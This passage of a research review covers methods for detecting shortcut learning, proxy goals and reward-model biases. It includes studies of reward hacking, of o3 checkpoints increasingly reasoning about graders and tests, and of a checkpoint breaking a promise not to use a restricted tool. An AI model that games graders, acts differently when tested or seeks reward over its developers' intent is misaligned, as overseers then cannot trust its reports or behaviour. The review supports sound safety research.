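Gradient Fingerprint requires the reviewer to read only 32 responses in all. In the experiments, a language model, GPT-5.3, did this instead of a person, without knowing what the loophole was.

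The model always identified the more honest group correctly, but it was much less reliable at judging how honest that group was. For code, it judged 94–100% of the sampled responses in the better group to be honest, while by the hint test only 55–59% of the group was. The responses nearest the centre may be more honest than the rest, but Wang and colleagues also say that the model tends to overrate honesty. A developer who relied on the model would have thought the group almost free of reward hacking.

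The reviewer also depends on the model's written reasoning, which the method was meant to avoid relying on. The gradients separate the responses into groups, but someone has to read the responses to learn which group is which. Wang and colleagues note that even hidden reward hacking can leave small inconsistencies in the text. If a model left none, the program could still produce two clean groups, but the reviewer would have no way to label them.

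The developers would learn from a correct label only that one group is cheating, not how. They would have to read further to discover that the identification numbers contained the answers. The researchers could confirm the labels with the hint test only because they had planted the loophole themselves.

### Writing the shortcut down as a test

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts instead with a description. A language model, GPT-4o, reads small batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that might be shortcuts. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is either true or false of any text.

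In their main task, a classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. One suggested pattern is that the hypothesis contains a negative word such as "not" or "never". The program can check all the training data for this pattern in moments.

GPT-4o produced 625 suggestions from 5,000 examples. The program removed duplicates and faulty code, which left 172. It then tested whether each pattern went with a particular label more often than chance would explain, repeated the test on data it had set aside, and kept the ten best. For example, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contains a negative word.

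A correlation in the data doesn't show that a model uses that correlation. UNMASK therefore looks first at conflict cases, which are examples where the pattern is present but the label is not the one it suggests, such as a hypothesis with "not" that the premise doesn't contradict. Because the shortcut is written as code, a simple search can find these cases without a reference model first having to make mistakes on them. If the classifier gives the suggested label unusually often in these cases, the pattern goes on to the last test.

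In that test, GPT-4o edits sentences to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The pattern's own code confirms that it is gone, and a different language model checks the label. For each edited pair, UNMASK measures

Δp = p(suggested label | edited text) − p(suggested label | original text)

If the classifier didn't use the pattern, the average should be close to zero. UNMASK counts a pattern as confirmed if the average is below −0.03 and the result is statistically significant.

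The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT, a small language model trained on this task, and six for RoBERTa, a later one. When the two sentences shared many words, removing the overlap lowered the probability of "implies" by 11 to 15 percentage points. Three patterns that misled BERT had no reliable effect on RoBERTa, which statistics about the data alone could not have shown.

The pattern that failed for both models had the strongest correlation, with an odds ratio of 10. The researchers correctly conclude that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the pattern, but this case is weak evidence for that conclusion. The pattern was so rare that only 27 edited pairs were available, and the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

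Langosco and colleagues did something similar by hand when they let the coin agent pass through the end wall. UNMASK automates that step for text.

### From patterns to groups

Each confirmed pattern can also replace missing group labels. On the toxic-comments task, UNMASK found ten patterns, including mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation. Together they covered six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators had marked, missing "male" and "female".

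Ravuru and Srivastava used these patterns to form balanced groups, then refitted only the last layer of each model. Worst-group accuracy was 71.8% for BERT and 72.1% for RoBERTa, compared with 59.0% and 55.7% after ordinary training. An earlier study reached 70.1% with the same kind of refitting and hand-made group labels. Code written by a language model can therefore do about as well as human annotation here, although the 70.1% figure comes from a separate experiment.

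The benefit depends on how developers use the groups. A simpler search for single words associated with toxicity found only insults and none of the demographic groups. Refitting BERT's last layer using that search gave 64.8%. But under a different training method, the word list reached 69.3% and UNMASK's patterns 66.0%.

UNMASK can also search the data used to train reward models, which learn from human preferences to score another model's responses. The researchers ran UNMASK's first stages on RewardBench2, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected responses.

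| Part of the collection | Pattern | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The prompt asks for personal information and the response refuses | Preferred responses | 161 |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred responses | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected responses | 6.4 |
| Ties | Names of Harry Potter's school houses | Preferred responses | 3.6 |
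| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred responses | 2.8 |

Some of these look like real faults in the labels, because a friendly opening doesn't make a proof correct. But refusing to reveal someone's personal information is often the right response, and the researchers attribute the house names to the topic of particular questions. The program ranks all of these by the same statistics, so a person has to separate the faults from the rest. The researchers didn't test whether any reward model relies on these patterns.

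### Reliance is not the same as a fault

A person still has to decide whether a confirmed pattern is a shortcut. On the toxic-comments task, the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them, along with any other listed patterns in the same comment, lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava list insults among the shortcuts, but an insult is often what makes a comment toxic.

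The researchers see the opposite result on film reviews as a sign that the test works. Words like "awful" and "superb" correlated strongly with negative and positive reviews, but removing them hardly changed the model's answers, and UNMASK confirmed none of them. They explain that such words are part of what the task measures. The same could be said of insults, yet the test found a large effect for those. So the test can show whether a model depends on a feature, but not whether it should.

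The edits are also imperfect. A human reviewer checked 100 that the program had accepted and found that 94 kept the correct label. When a text contains several patterns, GPT-4o removes them together, so the measured effect can exaggerate each pattern's importance.

### What a name adds, and what it leaves out

A cluster is a list of examples, so a reader has to look through some of them and guess what they share. A written pattern makes the guess explicit, so other people can dispute it, run it on new data or build a test around it. Once the proxy has a name, designers could also deliberately create conflict cases, which would supply the unlabelled inputs that ACE needs or the levels that an adversary might take a long time to find.

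Describing known kinds of cheating to a judge can also mislead it. Zhong and colleagues took six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's clusters and added them to the instructions for language models that judged whole runs on ImpossibleBench. They measured the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen dishonest run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. With the examples, this probability rose from 62% to 68% for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 97% to 93% for the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini. When the threshold was set so that 5% of honest runs were wrongly flagged, the share of dishonest runs that the stronger model caught fell from 86% to 58%. The instructions said that the list was incomplete, but the examples may still have made the model worse at detecting other kinds of cheating.

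The 97% also counts against relying on people, because a capable model achieved it with only instructions to look for cheating and no examples. The case for human judges is therefore strongest for misbehaviour that nobody would think to call cheating.

Language models can also name the groups instead of people. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, describes a system that clusters millions of steps taken by agents and has a language model name each cluster from a small sample. In its simplest version, the system assigns each new step to the nearest existing cluster, so a new kind of behaviour would get an old name. Dar warns that old categories can distort new data.

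UNMASK can find only shortcuts that GPT-4o suggests and that can be written as a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava say this rules out shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning. In one part of RewardBench2, none of 95 suggestions passed the statistical tests, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the data had no shortcuts or only ones they couldn't write as code. The best-known patterns in the sentence task, word overlap and negation, are also a fairly easy test of discovery, because researchers had published on them years earlier and GPT-4o's training data probably included that work.

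Goals are harder to test for in code than words are. A test for CoinRun could easily check whether the agent reached the right-hand end without the coin, but it is hard to see what code could detect that an assistant prefers looking helpful to being helpful. Hodoscope doesn't need such a definition, because a reviewer can notice something odd before being able to describe it. But the reviewer still has to know what the agent should have done. The copied code in Commit0 was easy to recognize as wrong because the task was to write it. Where developers can't say what a good result would look like, they may learn from a cluster of unusual actions only that one system behaves differently from another.

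## Whether the unwanted feature has to be the easier one to learn

A person who reads a cluster of odd actions can compare them with what the agent should have done. Just Train Twice and *environment inference*, Creager and colleagues' term for their search for a revealing split of the data, cannot make that comparison because they use only inputs and outcome labels. They treat whatever the reference model has learned as the shortcut. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that inputs and outcome labels alone are not enough to tell whether it is.

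### Two stories behind the same data

Suppose each training image shows a coloured handwritten digit, and the label is 0 or 1. The digit's shape agrees with the label in 75% of images and its colour in 85%:

| | Colour agrees with label | Colour disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape disagrees | 21.25% | 3.75% |

At least two processes could have produced these images, and in both, each of two laboratories supplies half of them. In the first, the laboratories label each digit by its shape, with mistakes in 25% of cases, and then colour it to match the label more often in one laboratory than in the other. In the second, they label each digit by its colour, with mistakes in 15% of cases, and the shape depends on the label to a varying degree.

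| | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape intended, laboratory 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Shape intended, laboratory 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Colour intended, laboratory 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Colour intended, laboratory 2 | 70% | 85% |

Once the images from the two laboratories are mixed, both processes give exactly the four percentages in the first table. An algorithm given only the mixed images and their labels must therefore treat both cases alike and will be wrong about one. Knowing which laboratory each image came from would distinguish the two cases, because only the intended feature, not the shortcut, agrees with the label equally often in both laboratories.

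Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues generalises the example. They define the intended features as the direct causes of the label. They show that, for any data that mixes several sources and contains a shortcut, a different causal story would produce the same inputs and labels equally often, but with part of the old shortcut among the intended features. More data of the same kind would not help to tell the two stories apart. This is also why DivDis and ACE leave the choice between hypotheses to a person.

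The theorem matters less in practice when the labels are perfect and the data contains some conflict cases. In Waterbirds, the bird matches the label in every image and the background matches it in only 95%, so anyone who assumes the labels are always correct can identify the bird as the intended feature. The data also fits another explanation, in which the background determines the label with 5% errors and the bird's appearance always follows the label, but nobody who knows where the labels came from would believe it. The adversary that searches for high regret relies on a similar assumption about its rewards. The full difficulty remains when the labels contain errors, or when the two features always agree, as in CoinRun.

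### The test on coloured digits

Lin and colleagues built both versions of the digit data and trained several kinds of model on each. The shortcut matched the label in only 10% of the test images, so a model that relied on it entirely would score about 10%.

| Method | Shape intended | Colour intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Extra weight on a first network's errors | 21.2% | 74.2% |
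| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Training with true environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the intended feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Environment inference did slightly better than training with the true environment labels when shape was the intended feature, but its accuracy collapsed when colour was. Colour is the better predictor in both training sets, so the reference model relies on it. The method then finds the split that makes colour look least reliable, and the new model relies on shape instead, whichever feature the designers intended. Accuracy on the training images was similar in both cases (72.5% and 74.0%), so a developer would have had no warning.

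Lin and colleagues conclude that such methods succeed by assuming that the reference model relies heavily or entirely on the shortcut. In practice, the reference model must therefore learn the shortcut first.

### When the shortcut does come first

One reply is that this assumption is often true. *Simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features before complex ones, is well documented, and researchers have proved versions of it for simplified networks. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) compares features by their noise-to-signal ratio, which is low for a feature that looks much the same in every example. If the shortcut's ratio is far below the intended feature's, the network's early answers depend almost entirely on the shortcut, even when the intended feature predicts the label better. *Mitigating Spurious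 Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that the network in another simplified model learns the shortcut faster early in training.

Being first also brings a lasting advantage, which Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated for a simplified network. Let ρ again be the share of training examples on which the shortcut gives the correct answer. A network that has learned only the shortcut should give its answers a probability of ρ. It then has an error of 1 − ρ left to correct on a share ρ of the examples, and an error of ρ on the rest, which makes 2ρ(1 − ρ) in total. A network that has learned nothing has an error of 1/2 everywhere. The signal for learning the intended feature therefore shrinks to

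2ρ(1 − ρ) ÷ 1/2 = 4ρ(1 − ρ)

of its original strength. At the 95% of Waterbirds, 19% of the signal is left. At 99% it is about 4%, and with complete correlation it is zero.

But Qiu and colleagues found that the assumption can fail. They trained networks on strings of +1s and −1s, which let them choose how hard each feature was to compute. In one task, the shortcut was the product of 4 entries and the intended feature was the product of 10. The network learned the shortcut long before the intended feature, and Just Train Twice picked out the conflict cases. In another task, both features were sums that a network can learn term by term, with 7 terms for the shortcut and 14 for the intended feature. The network learned parts of both at the same time.

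The researchers measured how well the inferred group matched the true group of conflict cases by dividing the number of examples in both groups by the number in at least one. A perfect match scores 1. On the second task the score never reached 0.5, and giving extra weight to the inferred group did not improve worst-group accuracy. The same happened with pairs of images in which the researchers had made the shortcut harder to recognise.

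Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks don't reveal this weakness, because their shortcuts are much simpler than their intended features. In Waterbirds, for example, a forest background is easier to recognise than a species of bird. High scores on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence of how a method would handle a shortcut nearly as complicated as the intended feature.

### Side information such as time or place

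Another reply is to replace the assumption with facts about where each example came from. Lin and colleagues suggest recording side information Z, such as the time or place at which someone collected the example. Their method divides the data using Z alone. It trains the model to minimise

average loss + λ × Σₖ (loss of the shared classifier in part k − loss of a classifier fitted to part k)

while it searches for the division that makes the sum as large as possible. Suppose the model uses a feature that predicted the label well last year but poorly this year. A classifier fitted to this year's data will then beat the shared one, so the penalty rises and pushes the model towards a feature that works equally well in both years.

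The method finds the intended features if Z meets two conditions:

- **Z adds nothing to the intended features.** Anyone who already knows them learns nothing more about the label from Z.
- **Z exposes every shortcut.** For each shortcut, some division based on Z changes how well it predicts the label.

Lin and colleagues proved that these conditions are necessary and, given some technical assumptions, sufficient. The first condition excludes any Z that directly causes the label or results from it. It also excludes environment inference, which lets a program assign each example freely to a part. Such a program could separate the digits by whether their shape agrees with the label, which would make shape look useless even if it were the intended feature.

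In a simulation, the intended feature agreed with the label 90% of the time throughout, while the shortcut agreed 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. With each example's time as Z, the method scored 85.4% in the worst of four test settings, almost the same as training with the true environment labels (85.5%). Ordinary training scored 57.3% and environment inference 16.8%.

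Results on real data were more mixed. In one task, the model recognised smiles in photographs where smiling correlated with gender. With a single attribute as Z, accuracy in the worst test setting was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. With seven attributes, such as youth and eyeglasses, it rose to 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for training with gender labels. In a task on types of land cover, accuracy on a continent missing from training was 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues explain that climate helps to predict land cover, which breaks the first condition.

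For a language model, developers could record the source of each task, the date, or which grader scored the answer. This takes little effort and doesn't require them to guess what the proxy goal is. But the second condition fails when the two goals are completely correlated, as they were in CoinRun, so no such record could have separated them there.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) object in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* that side information is often unavailable or expensive for data such as molecules, and that nobody can verify the two conditions without further assumptions. They instead require that the shortcut's link with the label vary between environments while the intended feature's link stays constant, and that one of the two be the better predictor in every environment. They then split the data into examples that an assistant model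 following the shortcut gets right and examples it gets wrong.

They present this as an answer to Lin and colleagues' example, but it is only a partial one. Both digit stories meet these requirements, because colour is always the better predictor (80% and 90% against 75% in one story, 85% against 80% and 70% in the other). The stories still produce the same mixed data. Someone has to know whether the better predictor is the shortcut before choosing an assistant model that follows it.

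### Which goals agents pick up

Langosco and colleagues argued early on that proxy goals will usually be easier to learn, because a hard goal in a complex environment comes with many subgoals that are simpler or that the agent can make progress on more often. For example, evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but people tend to care more about food and love.

Experiments on agents give this only partial support. Brown and Young modelled how quickly each feature of an object gains value for an agent training in a maze. Crosses gained value fastest and the colour black slowest. They fitted the model to agents trained on one goal, and it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two goals in sequence. Researchers might therefore be able to measure in advance which features an agent will learn easily, though Brown and Young tested only one kind of network in one kind of maze.

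Chance can also determine which feature an agent prefers. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze where Langosco and colleagues' agent had favoured a yellow gem over a red line. They concluded that the agents were detecting the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining with a different random seed could change an agent's preference. If chance also decides between two candidate goals, one reference model will make its errors where the proxy fails, and another will make them where the intended goal fails.

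### Measuring the strength of features in language models

The most direct evidence about language models comes from a 2026 study of *feature strength*. Its author ran it partly with an automated research system from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation.

One experiment paired text features so that they agreed in every training example. In one pair, all the computer code was in Spanish and all the ordinary prose was in English. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to sort these passages into two categories, labeled only X and Y in the prompt. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features conflicted, the model sorted the passages by language.

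The study covered 37 features, from capital letters to lying. They gave 663 usable pairs, and the author trained on each pair in both directions (Spanish code against English prose, and English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. Each feature then received a single number s, its strength, such that

margin of feature A over feature B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

The margin is the model's average log-odds in favour of A's answer on the conflict cases, so a margin of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1. As with chess ratings, the difference between two features' strengths is used to predict which one will win. To test this, each pair was left out in turn, and its winner was predicted from strengths calculated on the other pairs. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs after fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model, and for 96.5% with *probes*, simple classifiers that read the model's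 internal representations without changing it.

The language of a passage and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and an AI's references to itself were among the weakest. In one contest, the lying passages in training were emotional and the truthful ones calm. The model then classified a calm test passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. It put the passage in the same category as the calm, truthful ones, at odds of about 270 to 1.

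The ranking of features also seems to hold outside sorting. In earlier checks with 21 features, the author trained reward models on preferences in which better answers also had a particular style. The style features that won the sorting contests also dominated in these reward models. When the author trained language models to behave differently in the two categories, their behaviour on well-separated pairs depended on the feature that had won the sorting contest.

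### What changes the winner

Model size made some difference. In a model with 27 billion parameters, all the safety-related features were stronger after fine-tuning. Harmfulness gained the most and became more competitive, but the broad ranking stayed the same. This is still a small model by the standards of late 2026, so the trend with size may matter more than the ranking.

Naming the feature to sort by in the prompt had a larger effect. It shifted fine-tuning towards that feature in most contests, including most of those the feature had been losing. In the larger model, this worked even for lying. Naming the feature hardly affected the probes.

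This is encouraging for training, because developers can name the goal they intend even when they can't name the proxy. It is less convenient for methods that infer hidden groups, because if a clear instruction leads the reference model to learn the intended feature, its remaining errors will no longer point to the shortcut.

Reversing the correlation sometimes changed which feature the model learned. The model sorted by mood when the confident passages were happy and the hesitant ones sad, but by confidence when the moods were swapped. Similarly, when sycophancy was paired with either hesitant wording or remarks in parentheses, the model learned sycophancy in one direction of the correlation and the other feature in the reverse direction. A fixed strength for each feature cannot account for this. The author looked for an explanation but found nothing conclusive.

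Conflict cases usually helped the model learn the weaker feature. When one of the two kinds of conflict case, such as English code, was added to the training data with the label that the weaker feature called for, the model also got the other kind right in 69% of pairs. But this failed consistently when the stronger feature led by more than about 12.7, and the failures mostly involved safety-related behaviour such as lying. Giving extra weight to known conflict cases may therefore not be enough to teach honesty if a strong cue competes with it and the conflict cases are all of one kind.

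The author puts the chance that the overall story is correct at about 80%, but thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. They did not review the code in detail, and their biggest concern is how the passages were generated. The study leaves reinforcement learning for later work, so it includes no agents that learned a goal from reward.

### Surface cues and abstract proxies

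These results support the methods' assumption for one class of proxy. Suppose developers want a model to be honest, but the honest answers in its training data also tend to be calm. The model would probably learn tone before honesty. If the training data also included some calm lies and emotional truths, the model would get them wrong, and its errors would show where tone and honesty conflict, as in Waterbirds. Length, formatting and other features of style are probably in the same class.

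Other proxies may be no easier to learn than the intended goal. "Say what the grader would approve of" is about as abstract as "say what is true", and a model can't follow it without some idea of who is grading and what they reward. None of the 37 features corresponds to it. The nearest, sycophancy (going along with what the user says), was among the weakest.

A contest between two abstract features could well be close. In the close contests of the feature-strength study, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every input, and retraining sometimes changed which feature won. A reference model that gave the same answer to nearly every input would make many errors, but they would provide no information about either feature.

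Some researchers nevertheless describe the pursuit of reward as a simple goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it a natural hypothesis because it is simple and requires no extra reasoning about how reward serves some further end. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that one general motive can produce high-scoring behaviour in every context, so a network may need fewer parameters for it than for a long list of separate habits. But it also gives reasons to expect other outcomes. Habits suited to one context are faster to use, and the intended motives may have a head start because developers describe them explicitly.

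In this argument, a simple motive is one that needs few parameters, whereas Qiu and colleagues call a feature simple if a network learns it quickly. A motive that needs few parameters could still develop late, because the model must first learn that a grader exists and what it rewards. *The behavioral selection model* describes how this could happen. When a model is given a new kind of training task, it may have no habit that fits but still be able to predict which actions would score well. Training then strengthens the general motive to score well. This happens more often when the tasks are more varied.

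### Evidence that a proxy can grow late in training

Reasoning about graders increased during the training of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) studied a stretch of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment tasks. More general reasoning about rewards, grading and oversight also increased on capability tests. In one test, this kind of reasoning became more common even though the model's reasoning did not get longer, so length does not explain the rise.

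A model can think about a grader without pursuing its approval. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the model rarely succeeded at reward hacking during this period, and in one test its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured behaviour instead. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. In one set of documents, graders reward a certain way of writing code and the developer prefers the alternative. The other set reverses the two preferences. The researchers then calculated

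grader gap = (how often copy 1 uses the style) − (how often copy 2 uses it)

where copy 1 is the one that has learned that graders reward this style. If copy 1 uses it in 70% of programs and copy 2 in 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. Because the developer always wants the opposite, a model that serves the developer would have a negative gap. A model that had merely read a lot about the style would use it equally often in both copies.

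They applied this test to several checkpoints (saved versions) from o3's capabilities training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed fairly close to zero. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool it needed for its task. Whether it kept the promise depended heavily on whether the documents had described graders as rewarding success at any cost.

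The grader gap was also larger, as it should be, for a model trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. It averaged 86 points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained this way, compared with 33 for the original model.

If a proxy develops after the intended goal, error-based methods could do harm. Suppose an early reference model answers honestly, but the grader sometimes rewards a convincing wrong answer. The honest answers in those cases would count as errors, so Just Train Twice would give extra weight to the cases that reward the proxy. Environment inference made a similar mistake on the coloured digits, when it treated the feature the model had learned first as the shortcut and discarded the intended one.

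The calculation by Qiu and colleagues suggests that a proxy that grows late is probably earning some reward that the intended goal does not. A model that already earns full reward by pursuing the intended goal gets little signal to learn anything else.

### A measurement that would decide between them

The o3 results show that one proxy grew stronger, but not whether the model had learned the intended goal by then. To find out, researchers could take checkpoints from throughout an agent's training and test each on the same conflict cases, in which the intended goal and the grader's approval call for different actions. Contrastive documents are good for making these cases because they let researchers decide what the grader seems to want. At each checkpoint, researchers would also need to measure how reliably the agent pursues the intended goal when it has no information about a grader. The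 order in which the two tendencies appear would then show whether an early checkpoint can serve as a reference model.

| Order in training | What an early checkpoint's errors would contain |
|---|---|
| Proxy first, intended goal later | Mostly conflict cases, as in Waterbirds |
| Both together | A mixture, as when Qiu and colleagues used features of similar difficulty |
| Intended goal first, proxy later | Cases where the reward favours the proxy |

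A single training run would not be enough, since a different random seed changed the preferences of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents. The answer may also differ between proxies. For example, length may appear early and grader approval late. An easier first step would be to add "what the grader would approve of" to the list of 37 features and test it against honesty in models of several sizes. This would show whether the two are close in strength, but only a reinforcement learning experiment could show which an agent learns first.

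## Whether outcome labels can be trusted where the proxy and the goal part

When a reference model has learned the proxy first, its errors show up only when its predictions are compared with correct labels, so most annotation-free methods still need outcome labels. Just Train Twice picks out a photograph of a gull in a forest only because the model predicts "landbird" from the background and the label is "waterbird". If the person who labelled the photograph had also gone by the background, the label would be "landbird" and the model's prediction would appear correct.

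People rarely make that mistake when labeling birds, but someone grading a language model's answers may well like an answer for the same wrong reason the model gave it.

### Graders who like flattery

Suppose people have marked 1,000 answers as good or bad, and a model learns to predict their marks. The intended feature is truth and the shortcut is flattery. 950 of the answers are either both true and flattering or neither, so judging by truth or by flattery would give the same mark. Graders carelessly gave 19 of these (2%) the wrong mark. The other 50 are conflict cases, such as a blunt truth or a flattering falsehood.

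If the model goes by flattery alone, its error set contains every answer whose mark doesn't match its flattery:

| Conflicts in which graders favour truth | Conflict cases in the error set | Careless marks in the error set | Useful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 50% | 25 | 19 | 57% |
| 10% | 5 | 19 | 21% |
| 0% | 0 | 19 | 0% |

In the 10% row, the other 45 conflict cases are among the 976 answers that the model seems to have judged correctly. In the last row, the error set contains only careless marks, even though the model has completely learned the wrong feature.

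If the model had learned to tell the truth instead, the graders in the 10% row would mark it wrong on 45 conflict cases and, through carelessness, on 19 others. Giving those 45 cases extra weight would then teach it to flatter.

### How often reward models prefer the wrong answer

A reward model often does the grading, and researchers have measured several biases in these models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. To measure sycophancy, the researchers kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then changed the prompt so that the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models scored that wrong answer above the correct one in 24% to 63% of cases.

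Graders like these would favour truth in at most 37% to 76% of conflicts. In the flattery example, the error set would contain between 18 and 38 conflict cases, so about half to two-thirds of the set would be useful. That is better than the bottom rows of the table, but the reward models could answer all these questions when the user made no suggestion, and they would probably do worse on questions they found hard.

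The same study found a bias against hedging. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The effect of length varied between models. The researchers padded correct solutions to arithmetic problems from about 171 words to 477. The oldest reward model gave the padded solutions higher scores, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, gave them lower scores. These newer models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

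Formatting can matter even more. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The models scored the correct answer higher in 84% to 92% of pairs when it had the better formatting, but in only 34% to 54% when the incorrect answer did, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Some of this comes from the people whose preferences the reward models learn. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a widely used training set. When only one of two responses used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers also rewrote responses to exaggerate one of five features (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) and collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in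 39.4% of cases. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

### Removing a bias that has a name

Fein and colleagues tried a simple repair. They compared a reward model's internal representations of responses with and without a feature, such as hedging, and took the average difference as a direction p. They then removed that direction from each representation h:

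h − (p · h)p

This reduced the length and hedging biases, and average accuracy on a general test fell by less than one percentage point. It didn't work for sycophancy, because when the reward models agreed less often with a user's wrong suggestions, they also got worse in some other way, such as agreeing less often with correct ones.

Sun and colleagues tried a more targeted change. They used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, then switched off the ten that responded most reliably to formatting. Accuracy on the pairs where the wrong answer was better formatted rose by 7.3 points on average, to between 44% and 61%.

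Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but on sycophancy it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers call this overcorrection, because the original reward models already chose sycophantic responses less often than people did. That conclusion assumes the human votes are correct. If people are too fond of flattery, the retrained models may have improved on sycophancy.

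All three repairs require someone to name the bias first. UNMASK's search of preference data could suggest candidates, but a person still had to separate the faults from the legitimate patterns.

### Removing a bias that nobody has named

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can in principle use differences between graders to ignore biases nobody has specified. Suppose all graders care about truth, but one also likes long answers and another likes flattery. Only truth influences all of them, so a method that keeps just the shared features will discard length and flattery.

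The proof treats each grader's score as a weighted sum of hidden features plus random noise. It also requires enough variety among answers and graders. Most importantly here, it requires that every grader respond to all the intended features and that no unwanted feature influence every grader. The researchers acknowledge that nothing in the data could distinguish a bias shared by all graders from a real preference. In the flattery example, at least one grader must therefore be immune to flattery.

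Their experiments tested only the easier case, in which developers have named the bias. In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right" was associated with correct answers in the training data, and the researchers weakened that association in the test data. Their reward model's lowest accuracy across the tests was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) search for unnamed biases more directly by training a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another, without giving it a list of possible reasons. One explanation might be that the preferred response sounds more decisive. A second language model then makes the lower-scoring response more decisive and the higher-scoring one less so. If the lower score rises and the higher one falls, the explanation passes. The researchers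 train the explainer to produce explanations that pass rather than ones that fail. At best, 48% of its explanations passed, compared with 36% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, on the same reward model.

The method found six suspicious preferences in one reward model from just 50 pairs of responses, including preferences for padding, repeating the user's context, and adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges. He and colleagues added these behaviours to rejected responses and retrained three reward models on the modified data. As a control, they retrained copies on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy on a test of resistance to reward hacking, overall and for its sycophancy category.

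| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Overall | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| | Sycophancy | 68.6% | 66.2% | 72.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Overall | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| | Sycophancy | 77.6% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | Overall | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| | Sycophancy | 79.5% | 76.2% | 77.1% |

Ordinary data also produced more than half of each overall gain, so the discovered biases account for only part of the improvement. The sycophancy results are more informative because ordinary preference data made all three reward models worse at resisting sycophancy, as one would expect if the people or models that supplied those preferences sometimes rewarded it.

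This is a step towards finding biases that nobody foresaw, and it doesn't require recorded errors by the reward model. But the tests show only what the reward model scores highly. A language model, GPT-5.5, judged which of those preferences counted as biases, so it could have mistaken a bias it shared for a mark of quality.

### What wrong labels do to an error set

An error set can be useful even when many of its examples aren't conflict cases. In a single run on Waterbirds, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flagged about twice as many images as there were conflict cases, and worst-group accuracy still rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. The extra images had correct labels, so giving them more weight did little harm.

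Wrong labels are much more damaging. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, flipped a random share of the Waterbirds training labels and measured worst-group accuracy:

| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Grouping by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
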